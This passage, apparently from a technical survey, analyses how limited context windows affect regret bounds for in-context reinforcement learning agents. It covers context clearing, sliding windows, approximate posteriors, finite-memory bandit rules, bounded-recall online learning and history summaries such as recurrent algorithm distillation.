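The middle column probably understates the regret caused by a strict 40-record window. Each of the network's three layers reads the last 40 outputs of the layer below, and those outputs already summarise earlier records, so information can reach the agent from up to 118 records back. For such a network, w should be this longer reach rather than the window of a single layer.

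### Clearing the context in blocks

One guarantee survives for an agent with a limited context, provided that it clears the context deliberately. Suppose the agent empties its context every w steps, at the end of an episode, and starts again as if the task were new. Each block of w steps is then a complete run of the kind that the theorem covers. If the theorem bounds the expected regret of a run of w steps by c√w, the T/w blocks together have an expected regret of at most

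(T/w) × c√w = c√T × √(T/w).

The blocks are not independent, because they all share the same task, but expected values still add. The bound is √(T/w) times the full-history bound, and for a fixed w it grows linearly in T. The factor is 2 when each block covers a quarter of the run and 10 when each covers 1%.

For a run of 40 episodes with a one-episode window, as in the Dark Room test of Lee and colleagues, the factor is √40, or about 6.3. The bound for the full history was already about 350 times larger than the most the agent could lose, so multiplying it by 6.3 gives no useful number. The theorem's version of DPT also adds rewards to the dataset only between episodes. If it clears the dataset after every episode, it never uses a reward and follows the policy it would choose with no data in all 40 episodes. A better schedule is to fill the window in one episode, use those transitions in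 the next, and then clear them. This makes each block two episodes long and lowers the factor to √20, or about 4.5, although the input also needs room for the record of the current episode.

Clearing also means that pretraining only needs to cover runs of w steps. Corollary 6.2 requires pretraining datasets as long as the run, but with clearing they only need to be as long as a block. The saving is much larger for AD. In Lin and colleagues' guarantee for LinUCB, replacing a run of 1,000 steps with ten blocks of 100 reduces the required number of pretraining trajectories by a factor of about three million. Position encodings also restart with every block, so the model never receives a position it was not trained on.

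The derivation doesn't apply to a sliding window. Osband and colleagues' proof needs the drawn task and the true task to have the same distribution given the agent's data. They still do after a clearing, because every action in the context depends only on data that are also in the context, which makes the record compliant. A sliding window is generally not compliant, so the posterior the model computes from it is generally not the true one, and the first step of the proof fails.

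A sliding window can nevertheless perform better than clearing the context. In the two-bandit example, an agent that clears its record every ten pulls makes about 4.2 mistakes per block, so its regret after 1,000 pulls is about 85, compared with 70 for a sliding window of ten. When the block and window are 100 pulls long, the figures are about 32 and 9. The agent that clears its context starts each block with no data, while the one with a sliding window, once it is full, always has the last w pulls to use. Designers may therefore have to choose between an agent with a proven bound and one that probably loses less reward.

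### A posterior that is always slightly wrong

A windowed agent is also a posterior sampler with an inaccurate posterior, and inaccurate posteriors have a theory of their own. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether Thompson sampling keeps its low regret if the approximate posterior Q stays within a fixed distance ε of the exact posterior P at every step. They measured the distance by the α-divergence,

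D_α(P, Q) = [1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx] / [α(1 − α)],

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence from P to Q. As α approaches 0, it becomes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from Q to P. They showed that for any α and any ε, however small, the regret can be linear.

The failure takes two forms. If α is greater than 0, the approximation may explore too much. Suppose the exact posterior P is practically certain that the left arm is best, while the approximation Q gives the right arm a probability of 0.05. The KL divergence from P to Q remains only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, however much data the agent collects, and the agent keeps pulling the wrong arm 5% of the time.

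If α is less than 1, the approximation may explore too little. For example, the exact posterior might give the best arm a probability of 0.05 while the approximation gives it none. The KL divergence from Q to P is again about 0.05, but the agent never pulls the best arm. Phan and colleagues' construction for this case needs a prior under which the other arm's rewards reveal nothing about which arm is better, so that the exact posterior also stays the same.

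Forced exploration fixes the problem when α is zero or negative. At step t the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability p_t, and otherwise samples from the approximation. The probabilities p_t must shrink to zero, but their sum must be infinite. Setting p_t = 1/t meets both conditions and adds only about seven random pulls in the first 1,000 steps and 14 in the first million. These pulls make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm. If the approximation still gave the other arms a constant probability, its distance from the exact posterior would grow without bound when α ≤ 0. Since that distance is bounded, the approximation must concentrate on the best arm too. Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than T, even if ε is large. Forced exploration can't fix the problem when α > 0, because the over-exploring agent stays within the allowed distance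 regardless of the exact posterior.

An agent with a short window behaves like an over-exploring agent. In the two-bandit example with w = 10, the KL divergence from the full-history posterior to the agent's own never exceeds about 4.1, because ten pulls can make the agent at most 98.3% certain. The divergence in the other direction grows without limit, by about 0.03 per pull, because the full history makes the wrong task ever less likely while the agent keeps choosing the wrong arm 35% of the time. The condition for the repair therefore fails. Forced exploration wouldn't help this agent anyway, because the results of the extra pulls drop out of the window too.

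Later work found conditions under which a constant error does not worsen the regret rate. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) proves that Thompson sampling in linear bandits keeps its √T rate, with a larger constant, if two different α-divergences both stay bounded. It also shows that bounding only one is not enough. So if a windowed agent has linear regret in such a bandit, at least one of the two divergences must grow without limit. Other methods described in the paper reach the best rate by shrinking the error as data accumulate, which a model with a fixed window can't do once the window is full.

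*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses a sequence model to fill in outcomes the agent hasn't observed. The regret bound depends on the model only through its prediction loss on offline data, which is easier to check than a divergence from an exact posterior that nobody can compute. But if the window leaves out data that would improve the predictions, the lowest loss the model can reach rises and the regret bound gets weaker.

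### When the environment changes

Forgetting can be an advantage if the task changes during the run. Suppose the two-bandit example switches from task 1 to task 2 after 1,000 pulls. By then, the integer n of an agent with the full history is about 200. After the switch, n falls by 0.2 per pull on average, so the agent needs about another 1,000 pulls to get back to even odds. Its regret after 2,000 pulls is about 187. With a window of 100, the old evidence is gone 100 pulls after the switch, and the regret is only about 25. A window of ten adapts even faster, but the mistakes it makes even when the task isn't changing bring its total regret to about 140.

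Fiandri and colleagues found the same pattern in a bandit with ten arms, 50,000 steps and three abrupt changes. Ordinary Thompson sampling did best until the first change. Its regret then rose sharply, and from about step 12,000 a version with a sliding window of about 2,900 steps had the lowest regret of all the algorithms they compared.

The length of this window was no accident. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed a sliding-window version of UCB. If the rewards change J − 1 times, the number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most of order

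T ln w / (gap² × w) + (J − 1)w.

The first term is the regret from re-exploration, and the second counts up to w bad pulls after each change, until the outdated rewards have left the window. The best window is proportional to √(T ln T / (J − 1)), which gives regret of order √((J − 1) T ln T). The window therefore has to grow with the length of the run. With a fixed window, the first term is still linear in T, so a fixed context length doesn't give a √T guarantee even when rewards change. If the rewards never change, the second term is zero and the best window is the entire history.

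Garivier and Moulines also proved that if an algorithm's regret in a fixed bandit grows only like ln T, its regret is at least of order T/ln T in some version of that bandit with changes. This is because an agent that has almost stopped trying an arm can't notice when that arm improves. The re-exploration caused by a short window is wasted in a fixed task, but it helps the agent notice such improvements in a changing one.

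This doesn't restore the original guarantees for an agent with a short window, because a change in the task breaks another of their assumptions. Lee and colleagues' posterior and their definition of regret both assume a single task for all K episodes. After a change, the older transitions describe the previous task, so the theorem doesn't apply even to a model that reads the full history. Chen and colleagues point out that most earlier analyses of this kind assume a fixed task. Their own guarantee allows rewards to change, but it is for a model that still takes the full history as input.

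Run and Ding (2026) note in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that a longer context usually provides more evidence about the same thing when the task is fixed. If the task changes, an old transition may be outdated or misleading, though it may become useful again if earlier conditions return. A sliding window selects transitions only by age, so it discards those from a task that will come back later and keeps recent ones that a change has just made worthless. Run and Ding list a theory of finite contexts among the open problems.

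When an agent does better with a short context, forgetting outdated evidence may not be the reason. Wang and colleagues ran their MazeRunner agents for 4,000 steps, eight times as long as in training. When the maze changed every 1,000 steps, the agent that emptied its context reached 17.9 goals per 500 steps in the fourth maze, and the agent with the full history reached 0.4. The gap was about as large when the maze stayed the same throughout, with 19.2 and 0.8 goals in the last 500 steps. The full-history agent therefore failed even when it had no outdated evidence to forget, possibly because the run was much longer than those it was trained on.

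## Limits that hold for every rule with a short window

In the two-bandit example, posterior sampling with a window of ten pulls chose the wrong arm 35% of the time. Another rule does far better with the same window. The agent stays with one arm until it has lost ten times in a row, then switches to the other. An arm that loses with probability q produces a run of r losses after

(q^(−r) − 1) / (1 − q)

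pulls on average. For r = 10, that is about 15,900 pulls for the better arm and 411 for the worse one, so in the long run only 2.5% of pulls go to the worse arm.

| Rule | Wrong pulls in the long run | Regret after 1,000 pulls | Regret after 10,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling, window of 10 | 34.8% | 70 | 697 |
| Switch after 5 losses in a row | 15.5% | 33 | 313 |
| Switch after 10 losses in a row | 2.5% | 40 | 88 |
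| Switch after 20 losses in a row | 0.05% | 99 | 930 |

The rule works because the agent's current arm carries information about pulls that are no longer in the window. An agent that is still pulling the left arm has probably pulled it for a long time, and long runs are more likely on a good arm. A model pretrained on complete short datasets does not use this evidence.

The right number of consecutive losses to wait for depends on the bandit, however. An agent that waits for 20 does best in the long run, but if it starts on the worse arm, it stays there for about 68,000 pulls on average. Waiting for ten would cause the same problem if the arms won 90% and 80% of the time, because the worse arm would then take about 12 million pulls to lose ten times in a row.

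In 1956, Herbert Robbins asked how well an agent can do if its choice may depend only on the last r pulls and their outcomes. *The Robbins-Isbell Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Finite Memory* (Smith and Pyke, 1965) gives rules that are uniformly better than those of Robbins and Isbell. *Randomized Rules for the Two-Armed-Bandit with Finite Memory* (Samuels, 1968) then showed that adding randomness improves every rule proposed up to that point. Nobody had found the best rule when Cover and Hellman published *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* in 1970.

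### When the agent knows the time

In 1968, Thomas Cover solved a version of the problem in which the agent also knows how many pulls it has made. Cover and Hellman recount that remembering the last two pulls is then enough for the share of pulls on the better arm to approach 100%, whatever the two win rates are.

In a simpler scheme for the two-bandit example, a clock makes up for missing memory. One arm is the agent's current favourite, and the agent runs a series of tests on the other. The designers fix the start and end of every test in advance.

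1. On even steps, the agent pulls its favourite, which it can identify from its pull two steps earlier.
2. On odd steps, it pulls the other arm for as long as that arm keeps winning. After a loss, it pulls the favourite on odd steps too, until the next test.
3. If the other arm has won every time when the test ends, it becomes the new favourite.

One of the last two pulls is always from an even step and the other from an odd step. Together they show which arm is the favourite and whether the other arm has already lost in this test. The agent uses the clock to determine which pull came from the even step and when the test is over.

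If a test requires ten wins, the other arm passes with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, when it is the better one and 0.4¹⁰, or 0.01%, when it is the worse one. Suppose test number j requires 1.5 ln j wins, rounded up. The chance of passing then falls roughly like 1/j^0.77 for the better arm and 1/j^1.37 for the worse arm. These chances add up to infinity for the better arm but not for the worse one, so the better arm is certain to pass again and again, while the worse arm passes only a finite number of times. Eventually the better arm becomes the favourite for good. Unlike Cover's rule, this schedule requires knowing the two win rates.

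Guaranteeing that the share of pulls going to the better arm approaches 100% is much weaker than guaranteeing √T regret. In this scheme, each test of the worse arm involves about 1.7 pulls of that arm. After a million tests, each test takes 42 steps, so about 4% of pulls still go to the worse arm. Regret grows roughly like T/ln T.

The clock is also a form of memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz point out in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that a rule that changes with time needs unlimited memory to run, since the step count keeps growing. Chandrasekaran complained in 1970 that almost all the proposed finite-memory procedures use some sort of hidden memory, and that randomization needs memory too. For a transformer, storing the step count is a small practical burden, because 20 bits can count a million steps and the program that runs the agent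 can keep the count.

Most models in this literature receive no count of elapsed steps once their window is full. Position encodings usually give only a token's place in the window, and a full window has the same places at every step. Lee and colleagues' DPT doesn't use position encodings at all. Lin and colleagues' token numbers would work as a clock if the designers kept counting after dropping old tokens, but only up to the largest number used in training. An environment can also reveal the time, for example through a step counter in the observation. Whether a limit on clockless rules applies to an agent therefore depends on its whole input, not only on the length of its window.

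A clock makes rules like Cover's possible, but a model would still have to learn one. DPT's training objective does not reward a model for using its pulls to record information that it can read later.

### Machines with a fixed number of states

An agent with a fixed window and no clock cannot bring its share of wrong pulls down to zero. This follows from the main result of Cover and Hellman, who studied an agent whose entire memory is a number from 1 to m. After each pull, the agent updates this number using only its old value and the latest arm and outcome, and the number determines the next pull. The update may be random, but the rule must be the same at every step.

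Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, with the same two coins in opposite positions. Let ℓ be the largest factor by which a single outcome can change the odds between the tasks. The share of pulls on the better coin is then at most

ℓ^(m−1) / (ℓ^(m−1) + 1)

in the long run. The proof compares how often the agent occupies each memory state in the two tasks. The probability of moving from one state to another can differ between the tasks by a factor of at most ℓ. If the states are in order of how strongly they favour the first task, this limits the change in the ratio of occupation times between neighbouring states to ℓ². Over all m states the ratio can change by at most ℓ^(2(m−1)), and if the agent does equally well in both tasks, the formula follows.

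If two coins come up heads 90% and 80% of the time, tails is twice as likely on the worse coin, so ℓ = 2 and a rule with five states can choose the better coin at most 94% of the time. If the coins instead come up heads 50% and 50.1% of the time, ℓ is about 1.002, and even a rule with 500 states can choose the better coin at most about 73% of the time.

A machine with its states in a line can come as close to the limit as the designer likes. In the middle states it uses both arms equally often, and a win moves it one step towards the end that favours the winning arm. At either end it almost always pulls the favoured arm. In the two-bandit example ℓ is 1.5, so ten states are enough to bring the share of wrong pulls close to 2.5%. But the machine does this by leaving its end states very rarely, so it can take a long time to correct a wrong conclusion, like an agent that waits for 20 losses.

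A window of w pulls in a bandit with two arms and two outcomes has 4^w possible contents, so it is a special case of such a memory with m = 4^w states. Any rule without a clock that reads only this window therefore has linear regret in the two-bandit example. However, the formula gives only a very weak lower bound on the slope. For w = 10, there are about a million states, and the lower bound on the share of wrong pulls has more than 180,000 zeros after the decimal point.

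An agent with a window has a higher minimum error rate than the formula gives, because it cannot freely choose what the window holds. Each step adds the latest pull and removes the oldest. For w = 1, the formula gives a minimum of 23%, but even the best rule, which stays after a win and switches after a loss, is wrong 40% of the time.

### Rewards with no fixed pattern

So far each arm has had a constant win rate. Online learning theory also studies rewards that an adversary may choose in any way. In the usual version, the learner gets full feedback, meaning that after each round it sees what every action would have earned. Regret is the difference between the total reward of the best single action in hindsight and the learner's total reward.

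*Online Learning with Bounded Recall* (Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2024) proves that a learner choosing among A actions has regret per round of at least order √(ln A / w) if it sees only the rewards of the last w rounds. The hard case alternates between w rounds in which the best action is barely better than the rest and w rounds in which every action has zero reward. After the zero-reward rounds, the window contains only zeros, so the learner faces the same problem from scratch each time the pattern repeats. For a fixed w, total regret therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds T.

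A learner can match this limit by restarting Hedge, a standard method, every w rounds. Hedge gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward so far. Restarting is like clearing the context in blocks, and the learner must know when the next restart is due.

It might seem better to run Hedge on the last w rounds at every step, as a sliding window does. Schneider and Vodrahalli show that this can fail badly. For w = 30, their example is a pattern of 90 rounds with two actions. Hedge behaves almost like a learner that follows whichever action has earned more within the window:

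| Rounds | Action that pays 1 | Action the learner takes | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | first | first | 30 |
| 31–45 | second | first | 0 |
| 46–50 | second | second | 5 |
| 51–60 | first | second | 0 |
| 61–90 | neither | either | 0 |

The learner earns a total reward of about 35, while the first action alone would have earned 40. The shortfall arises in rounds 51 to 60, when each new reward for the first action enters the window just as an old one leaves. The first action's total in the window stays the same, so the learner doesn't respond to the new rewards. If the pattern repeats, the learner loses 1/18 of a unit per round throughout the run, and a longer window doesn't help if the adversary lengthens the pattern to match. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) reports that no choice of Hedge's learning rate prevents linear regret even when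 the window covers a tenth of the run. With that window, restarts give regret of order √T.

A learner can reach the best possible rate without a clock. At each step, it picks a random starting point within the window and applies Hedge only to the rounds since then. On average, this is the same as running w learners side by side, each restarting at a different time, so it has the same guarantee. Recent rounds count for more because they come after more of the possible starting points.

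### Why order matters

This uneven weighting is essential, because Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that a rule without a clock has constant regret per round if it ignores the order of the rewards in its window. If any sequence of w rewards repeats indefinitely, every full window contains the same rewards in a different order, so the rule always gives the same action probabilities. To keep its regret low on this sequence, it must favour the action that is rewarded more often in the window. It therefore behaves much like the learner in the table and fails on the same pattern.

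An ideal DPT model also ignores order in a bandit, as any exact posterior sampler does. The main reason is that pretraining on fixed bandits teaches the model to treat a win as equally good evidence wherever it occurs in the window. The published model also lacks position encodings, but adding them wouldn't remove the problem, and a transformer without them can still infer some of the order if each token attends only to earlier ones.

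These theorems don't carry over directly to DPT. Their learner reads only past rewards, whereas a transformer's context also contains its past actions. An agent that keeps pulling its favourite arm through 30 empty rounds still has a record of which arm it favoured, so the empty rounds don't erase that information from its window. But a bandit agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, which makes learning harder. Schneider and Vodrahalli leave the extension to bandits as an open question.

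### Making a trained predictor safe against surprises

A pretrained model does well on data like its training data, and designers might want to keep that performance while adding a guarantee for all other data. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is possible. In its setting, a model predicts the next state of the world from earlier states, and a decision maker chooses an action based on the prediction. The decision maker knows the reward for each action in each state and sees the true state after every round. The paper explicitly distinguishes this full-feedback setting from bandits, where the agent has to learn the rewards of its actions.

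The decision maker takes action a with probability proportional to exp(U(a)/η), where U(a) is the expected reward of a under the model's prediction. Because η is small, it nearly always takes the action that looks best. A model is low-regret if the regret per round of this procedure vanishes on every sequence. One such model predicts each state with roughly its past frequency, which makes the decision maker behave like Hedge. A model that always assigns probability 1/3 to the next bit being 1 is not low-regret, because the decision maker keeps guessing 0 even if every bit is 1.

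With the full history, any model can become low-regret through a very small change. The modified model follows the original until the regret since the first round is larger than chance would plausibly explain, and then switches permanently to the frequency-based predictions. If the data really come from the original model's distribution, the switch almost never happens. For |A| actions and T rounds, the distributions of the two models over whole sequences differ by at most |A|/T^α in total variation distance, where the designers choose α. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

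Theorem 4.1 shows that, with a limited window, it can be impossible to stay close to the original model and also guarantee low regret. The task is to guess the next bit, and the window covers L = T/2 rounds, half of the run. Mohri and colleagues construct a model for which every alternative with the same window either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or has regret of more than 1/24 per round on some sequence.

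The construction uses a de Bruijn sequence, a cycle of bits that contains every string of length L exactly once. For L = 2, one such cycle is 0011. The original model predicts that each pair of bits will continue as in the cycle, and a second process always does the opposite:

| Last two bits | Next bit in the original model | Next bit in the opposite process |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
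| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

Both processes begin with two random bits. The original then generates 00110011… from some point in the cycle, while the opposite process generates all zeros, all ones or alternating bits. At every step, each of the four possible pairs of consecutive bits is equally likely in either process, so a model that sees only the last two bits has no evidence about which process generated them. If it stays close to the original model, it will be wrong nearly all the time in the opposite process, and if it hedges, it will no longer be close to the original.

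The proof quantifies this trade-off. Let α now be the share of windows in which the new model gives the original's next bit a probability of at least 2/3. The new model's distance from the original is at least (1 − α)/3, and its regret per round in the opposite process is at least α/3 − 1/4. The distance and the regret add up to at least 1/12, so they can't both be below 1/24.

Total variation over whole sequences is a strict measure. In the paper's experiments, two transformers trained on the same distribution from different random seeds were about 0.42 apart, although their predictions for a single bit differed by less than 0.02 on average. The impossibility result doesn't depend on this strictness, because in the proof the difference appears in the first prediction after the window fills. It does depend on an artificial original model. Other models with the same window are low-regret,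 with regret of order 1/√L per round, and the theorem doesn't establish how many useful models resemble the bad case.

In the small example, one more bit would settle the matter. A model that sees three bits can check whether the third followed the cycle. Theorem 4.2 turns this into a general method for decisions between two actions. The new model has a longer window L′, of which L tokens feed the original model and the remaining L′ − L provide room to check its record. The method runs the full-history procedure from every possible starting point in this extra stretch and averages the resulting decisions, as in the random-start version of Hedge. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret per round is of order

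1/√(L′ − L).

For a run of a million rounds with α = 1, the theorem's constants keep the full bound above 0.5, the most that random guessing can lose per round, until there are about 900 extra tokens. With 10,000 extra tokens the bound is 0.16, and with 100,000 it is 0.06. If the number of extra tokens stays fixed as the run gets longer, the bound on total regret is again linear in T.

Mohri and colleagues also trained small transformers on the modified distributions. The modified model had vanishing regret on all eight types of sequence they tried. It also kept the original model's advantage on the original training distribution, beating the best fixed guess by about 0.16 per round. The sequences and the context were both 1,024 bits long, so these experiments support the full-history result but do not test the longer-window method.

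### A window and a memory of the same size

Many of these limits come from what the window stores rather than how much. In the two-bandit example, an agent that keeps the integer n does as well as one with the full history, and n fits into 15 bits over 10,000 pulls. A raw record takes two bits per pull, so 15 bits would hold seven pulls.

Berg and colleagues make the same comparison for a simpler problem, deciding which of two known probabilities of heads a single coin has. With 20 bits, an agent can store the last 20 outcomes. If it instead stores the number of heads and the number of tosses, it can cover about 1,400 outcomes. Watching for a long run of heads or a long run of tails is better still. With S memory states, the probability of error falls exponentially in S when watching for runs, exponentially in √S when counting, and only as a power of S when storing the outcomes themselves.

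The gap is just as wide with adversarial rewards. For two actions that pay 0 or 1, Hedge needs to store only the difference between their totals, which takes 21 bits for a million rounds. Its regret per round is of order 1/1,000. A window of 21 bits holds the rewards of ten rounds, and no rule that uses only those rewards can guarantee regret per round below order 1/√10, or about 0.3. With many actions, storing even one total per action can take a lot of memory, and *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) and *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) study how much less memory is enough.

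In a five-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, UCB uses counts of the pulls and wins for each arm. Over a million pulls, these counts take up about 200 bits, the same space as a raw record of 60 pulls. The counts are enough for sublinear regret, while a sliding window of 60 pulls gives linear regret.

To use its memory this way, an agent must be able to write to it freely, as the trained memory modules in some newer models allow. A standard transformer can write to its context only by acting. With two arms, each pull can record at most one bit, and in the two-bandit example the agent loses 0.2 units of reward whenever it has to pull the wrong arm to record the bit it wants.

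## Replacing the history with a summary

The program that runs the agent can keep a summary of the whole run outside the model, update it after every transition, and put it in the context instead of the raw history. The regret guarantees still hold if the summary is a sufficient statistic, but they generally don't if it is approximate or learned.

### Exact summaries

In Lee and colleagues' posterior, each recorded transition contributes one factor. If a task has finitely many states and its rewards are 0 or 1, many of these factors are equal and we can group them:

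P(τ | D) ∝ P_pre(τ) × Π_{s,a,s′} P_τ(s′ | s, a)^N(s,a,s′) × Π_{s,a} p_τ(s, a)^Y(s,a) (1 − p_τ(s, a))^(N(s,a) − Y(s,a)).

Here N(s, a, s′) is the number of times action a in state s led to state s′, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and Y(s, a) is the total reward it received for doing so. The probability of a reward in task τ is p_τ(s, a). The order of the transitions doesn't matter, so the counts and reward sums determine the posterior.

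For a linear bandit, suppose the unknown reward weights have a normal prior with variance v in every direction, and the noise is normal with variance σ². If arm x_j gave reward r_j at step j, the summary consists of a d × d matrix and a vector:

X = Σ_j x_j x_jᵀ and y = Σ_j r_j x_j.

The posterior is then normal with covariance (X/σ² + I/v)⁻¹, and its mean is this covariance times y/σ². The matrix is symmetric, so only d(d + 1)/2 of its entries need storing.

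| Task | Exact summary | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 0/1 rewards | pulls and wins for each arm | 2A | 10 numbers for 5 arms |
| Gaussian linear bandit | X and y | d(d + 1)/2 + d | 20 numbers for d = 5 |
| Tabular task with 0/1 rewards | transition counts and reward sums | S²A + SA | 50,500 numbers for 100 states and 5 actions |
| Any task from a known list of M | relative likelihood of each task | M − 1 | 79 numbers for 80 goals |

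None of these sizes depends on the length of the run, but the table for a tabular task can be larger than the raw record of a short run. At four numbers per transition, the raw record for a task with the dimensions of Dark Room stays smaller than the full table through the first 126 episodes. Knowledge of the task can make the summary much smaller. In Dark Room only the goal is unknown, so 100 bits are enough to mark the squares that the agent has ruled out.

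Suppose the designers pretrain a DPT model on summaries instead of datasets. For each summary, the ideal model predicts the average of the full-history predictions over all datasets with that summary. If the pretraining data are compliant, these datasets all give the same posterior, so their predictions are identical and averaging doesn't change them. Under Assumption 1, now applied to summaries, the model acts exactly like one that reads the full history, and Lee and colleagues' bounds hold with the same √T rate. The summary must cover every transition since the first episode. In tasks with longer episodes, the model still needs ξ, the record of the current episode.

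For AD, the summary must contain whatever the source algorithm uses. UCB uses only the pulls and total reward of each arm, and LinUCB uses only X and y. Given this summary, the dropped transitions add no information about the target action, so the missing information is zero and no longer sets a lower limit on the error ε in Lin and colleagues' Assumption A. Their Theorem 6 still applies, because a summary followed by a network is also a map from the record to action probabilities. However, their explicit constructions take raw records as input, so a designer would have to adapt those proofs.

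A summary has a fixed size, so it avoids the limit of the context window, but it doesn't remove the limit set by the pretraining length. Its counts still grow with the history, and a model pretrained only on counts up to 500 may not handle counts of 50,000 correctly. However, longer pretraining histories take much less computation to generate as summaries. Corollary 6.2 assumes uniformly random state–action pairs, so the designers can draw the counts for a dataset of any length directly from their joint distribution, without simulating each transition.

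Small exact summaries don't always exist. Under some regularity conditions, the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem implies that independent rewards have a sufficient statistic of fixed size only if their distributions belong to an exponential family, such as normal distributions or coin flips. With Cauchy noise, which produces frequent extreme values, the posterior depends on every reward. Counting also fails to shorten the history if the agent sees camera images that never repeat exactly, because the table of counts is then a copy of the record.

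A known list of M tasks is an exception, since the program can keep a running likelihood for each task whatever the reward distribution. But the program must know the probabilities in every task, and the summary is useless for tasks that aren't on the list, such as those with the 20 unseen goals in Lee and colleagues' Dark Room test.

For AD, the source algorithm can be the obstacle to summarizing the history. Ma and colleagues use PPO as the source algorithm in their grid and robot tasks, with two networks that each have two hidden layers of 64 units. Each network has more than 4,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, and the next action depends on them.

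### What it takes to evaluate a fixed policy

Zhao and colleagues calculate how far a transformer can compress its context for temporal-difference learning under a fixed policy. Let r̂ be the vector of average rewards observed in each state, P̂ the matrix of observed transition frequencies and γ the discount on future reward. Starting from zero, the estimate after ℓ rounds of learning from the record is

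v_ℓ = r̂ + γP̂ r̂ + (γP̂)² r̂ + … + (γP̂)^(ℓ−1) r̂.

Each round adds one vector, which accounts for the reward one step further into the future. The Krylov dimension is the number of these vectors that are linearly independent. If a new vector is a linear combination of earlier ones, the context doesn't need a new entry for it.

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, each of which gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The vectors (1, 1), (0.9, 0.9), (0.81, 0.81) and so on are all multiples of the first, so the Krylov dimension is 1. If the rewards are 1 and 2, the vectors are (1, 2), (1.8, 0.9), (0.81, 1.62) and so on. The first two are independent and the third is a multiple of the first, so the dimension is 2. It would also be 2 if the rewards were 1 and 1.0001, so a negligible difference in reward can change the exact requirement.

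Zhao and colleagues prove that the Krylov dimension, k, is the smallest number of context tokens that reproduces every round exactly, if a fixed linear map converts the context into values. They also build a transformer that achieves this minimum. Each token holds about 2S numbers for S states, so the memory is of order Sk, regardless of how many transitions the agent has recorded. No compression method that varies continuously with the data can handle all tasks with the same k using less than about half this memory.

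One of their test tasks has 480 states in 12 groups. The agent always moves to a random state in the next group, and only one group gives a reward. States in the same group have the same value, so k is 12. The compressed context takes up 49 KiB, compared with 229 KiB for the raw record of 19,200 transitions and 102 KiB for the nonzero transition frequencies.

A context with fewer than k tokens can't be exact. For m tokens, the best achievable worst-case error is of order

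γ^m × max{1, 1/(m(1 − γ))},

relative to the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.99, this expression is about 9 for 10 tokens, 1.2 for 50, 0.37 for 100 and 0.13 for 200. For comparison, the values themselves can be up to 100 times the size of the rewards. The theorem places the error between 1/64 of the expression and about seven times it. Storing the estimates from selected rounds, and using the latest stored estimate in between, is enough to achieve this rate. If the context instead stores only the first m vectors, the worst-case error is γ^m/(1 − γ), or about 90 for 10 tokens.

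Many tasks are easier than the worst case. In a randomly generated task with 200 states and a dense transition matrix, a compressed context accurate to 1% took up 15.7 KiB, 88.7% less than the 139 KiB needed for the usual sufficient statistics. But the saving depends on the task. In a grid world with 126 states, where each state leads to only a few others, the compressed context was larger than the statistics, at 38.5 KiB compared with 5.7 KiB. The savings also apply only to what the agent keeps after compression. While compressing a 480-state task, the transformer needed about 10,800 KiB.

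These results concern evaluation, not exploration or regret. The compressed context contains average rewards and transition frequencies, but not the number of visits behind them. The same context can therefore result from three visits to each state or three million, although an agent should explore much more in the first case. Without visit counts, the agent also can't work out how much a new transition should change the averages, so it would have to keep the original statistics as well. Zhao and colleagues leave the extension to choosing actions open.

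They specified the weights of the compressing network by hand. When they trained ordinary transformers to compress the estimates instead, extra tokens soon stopped helping. Training didn't find the right summary even when the context had room for it. With up to 24 tokens, the error stayed at 0.5 or above, while the hand-built contexts reached 0.10 and 0.03.

### Recurrent algorithm distillation

Ma and colleagues train an AD model to write its own summary. Their method, recurrent algorithm distillation (RAD), uses one transformer to choose actions and another to compress old experience into a fixed number of latent tokens, which are vectors with no predefined meaning. In the bandit version, the agent has 15 latent tokens and room for 50 recent transitions. It repeats the following steps:

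1. The first transformer chooses an action from the latent tokens, the recent transitions and the current observation.
2. The program adds the new transition to the recent ones.
3. When there are 50 recent transitions, the second transformer reads them together with the old latent tokens and produces 15 candidate tokens.
4. A learned gate decides, for each number in each token, how much of the old value to keep and how much of the candidate to use.
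5. The program keeps the last five transitions, drops the other 45 and continues.

The first compression has no old tokens to combine, so it uses the candidates directly.

In the first phase of training, the compressor learns to produce tokens from which another network can reconstruct the original transitions. In the second, all the parts learn together to predict the source algorithm's actions after one or more rounds of compression. For the grid and robot tasks, the number of rounds gradually increases, but the training signal passes back through only the last five or six. In Dark Room, this covers about 125 transitions, or six episodes. Training therefore does little to directly teach the compressor to keep information that will matter only much later.

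Ma and colleagues also ran RAD on their Delayed-Bandit test, in which a delay without rewards separates two sets of 50 pulls. The source algorithm is UCB, which ignores the delay when it updates its counts. They trained on 1,000 tasks with a delay of 50 steps and tested on 100 new ones. RAD matched UCB even with delays of 100 and 200 steps, which neither AD model handled well.

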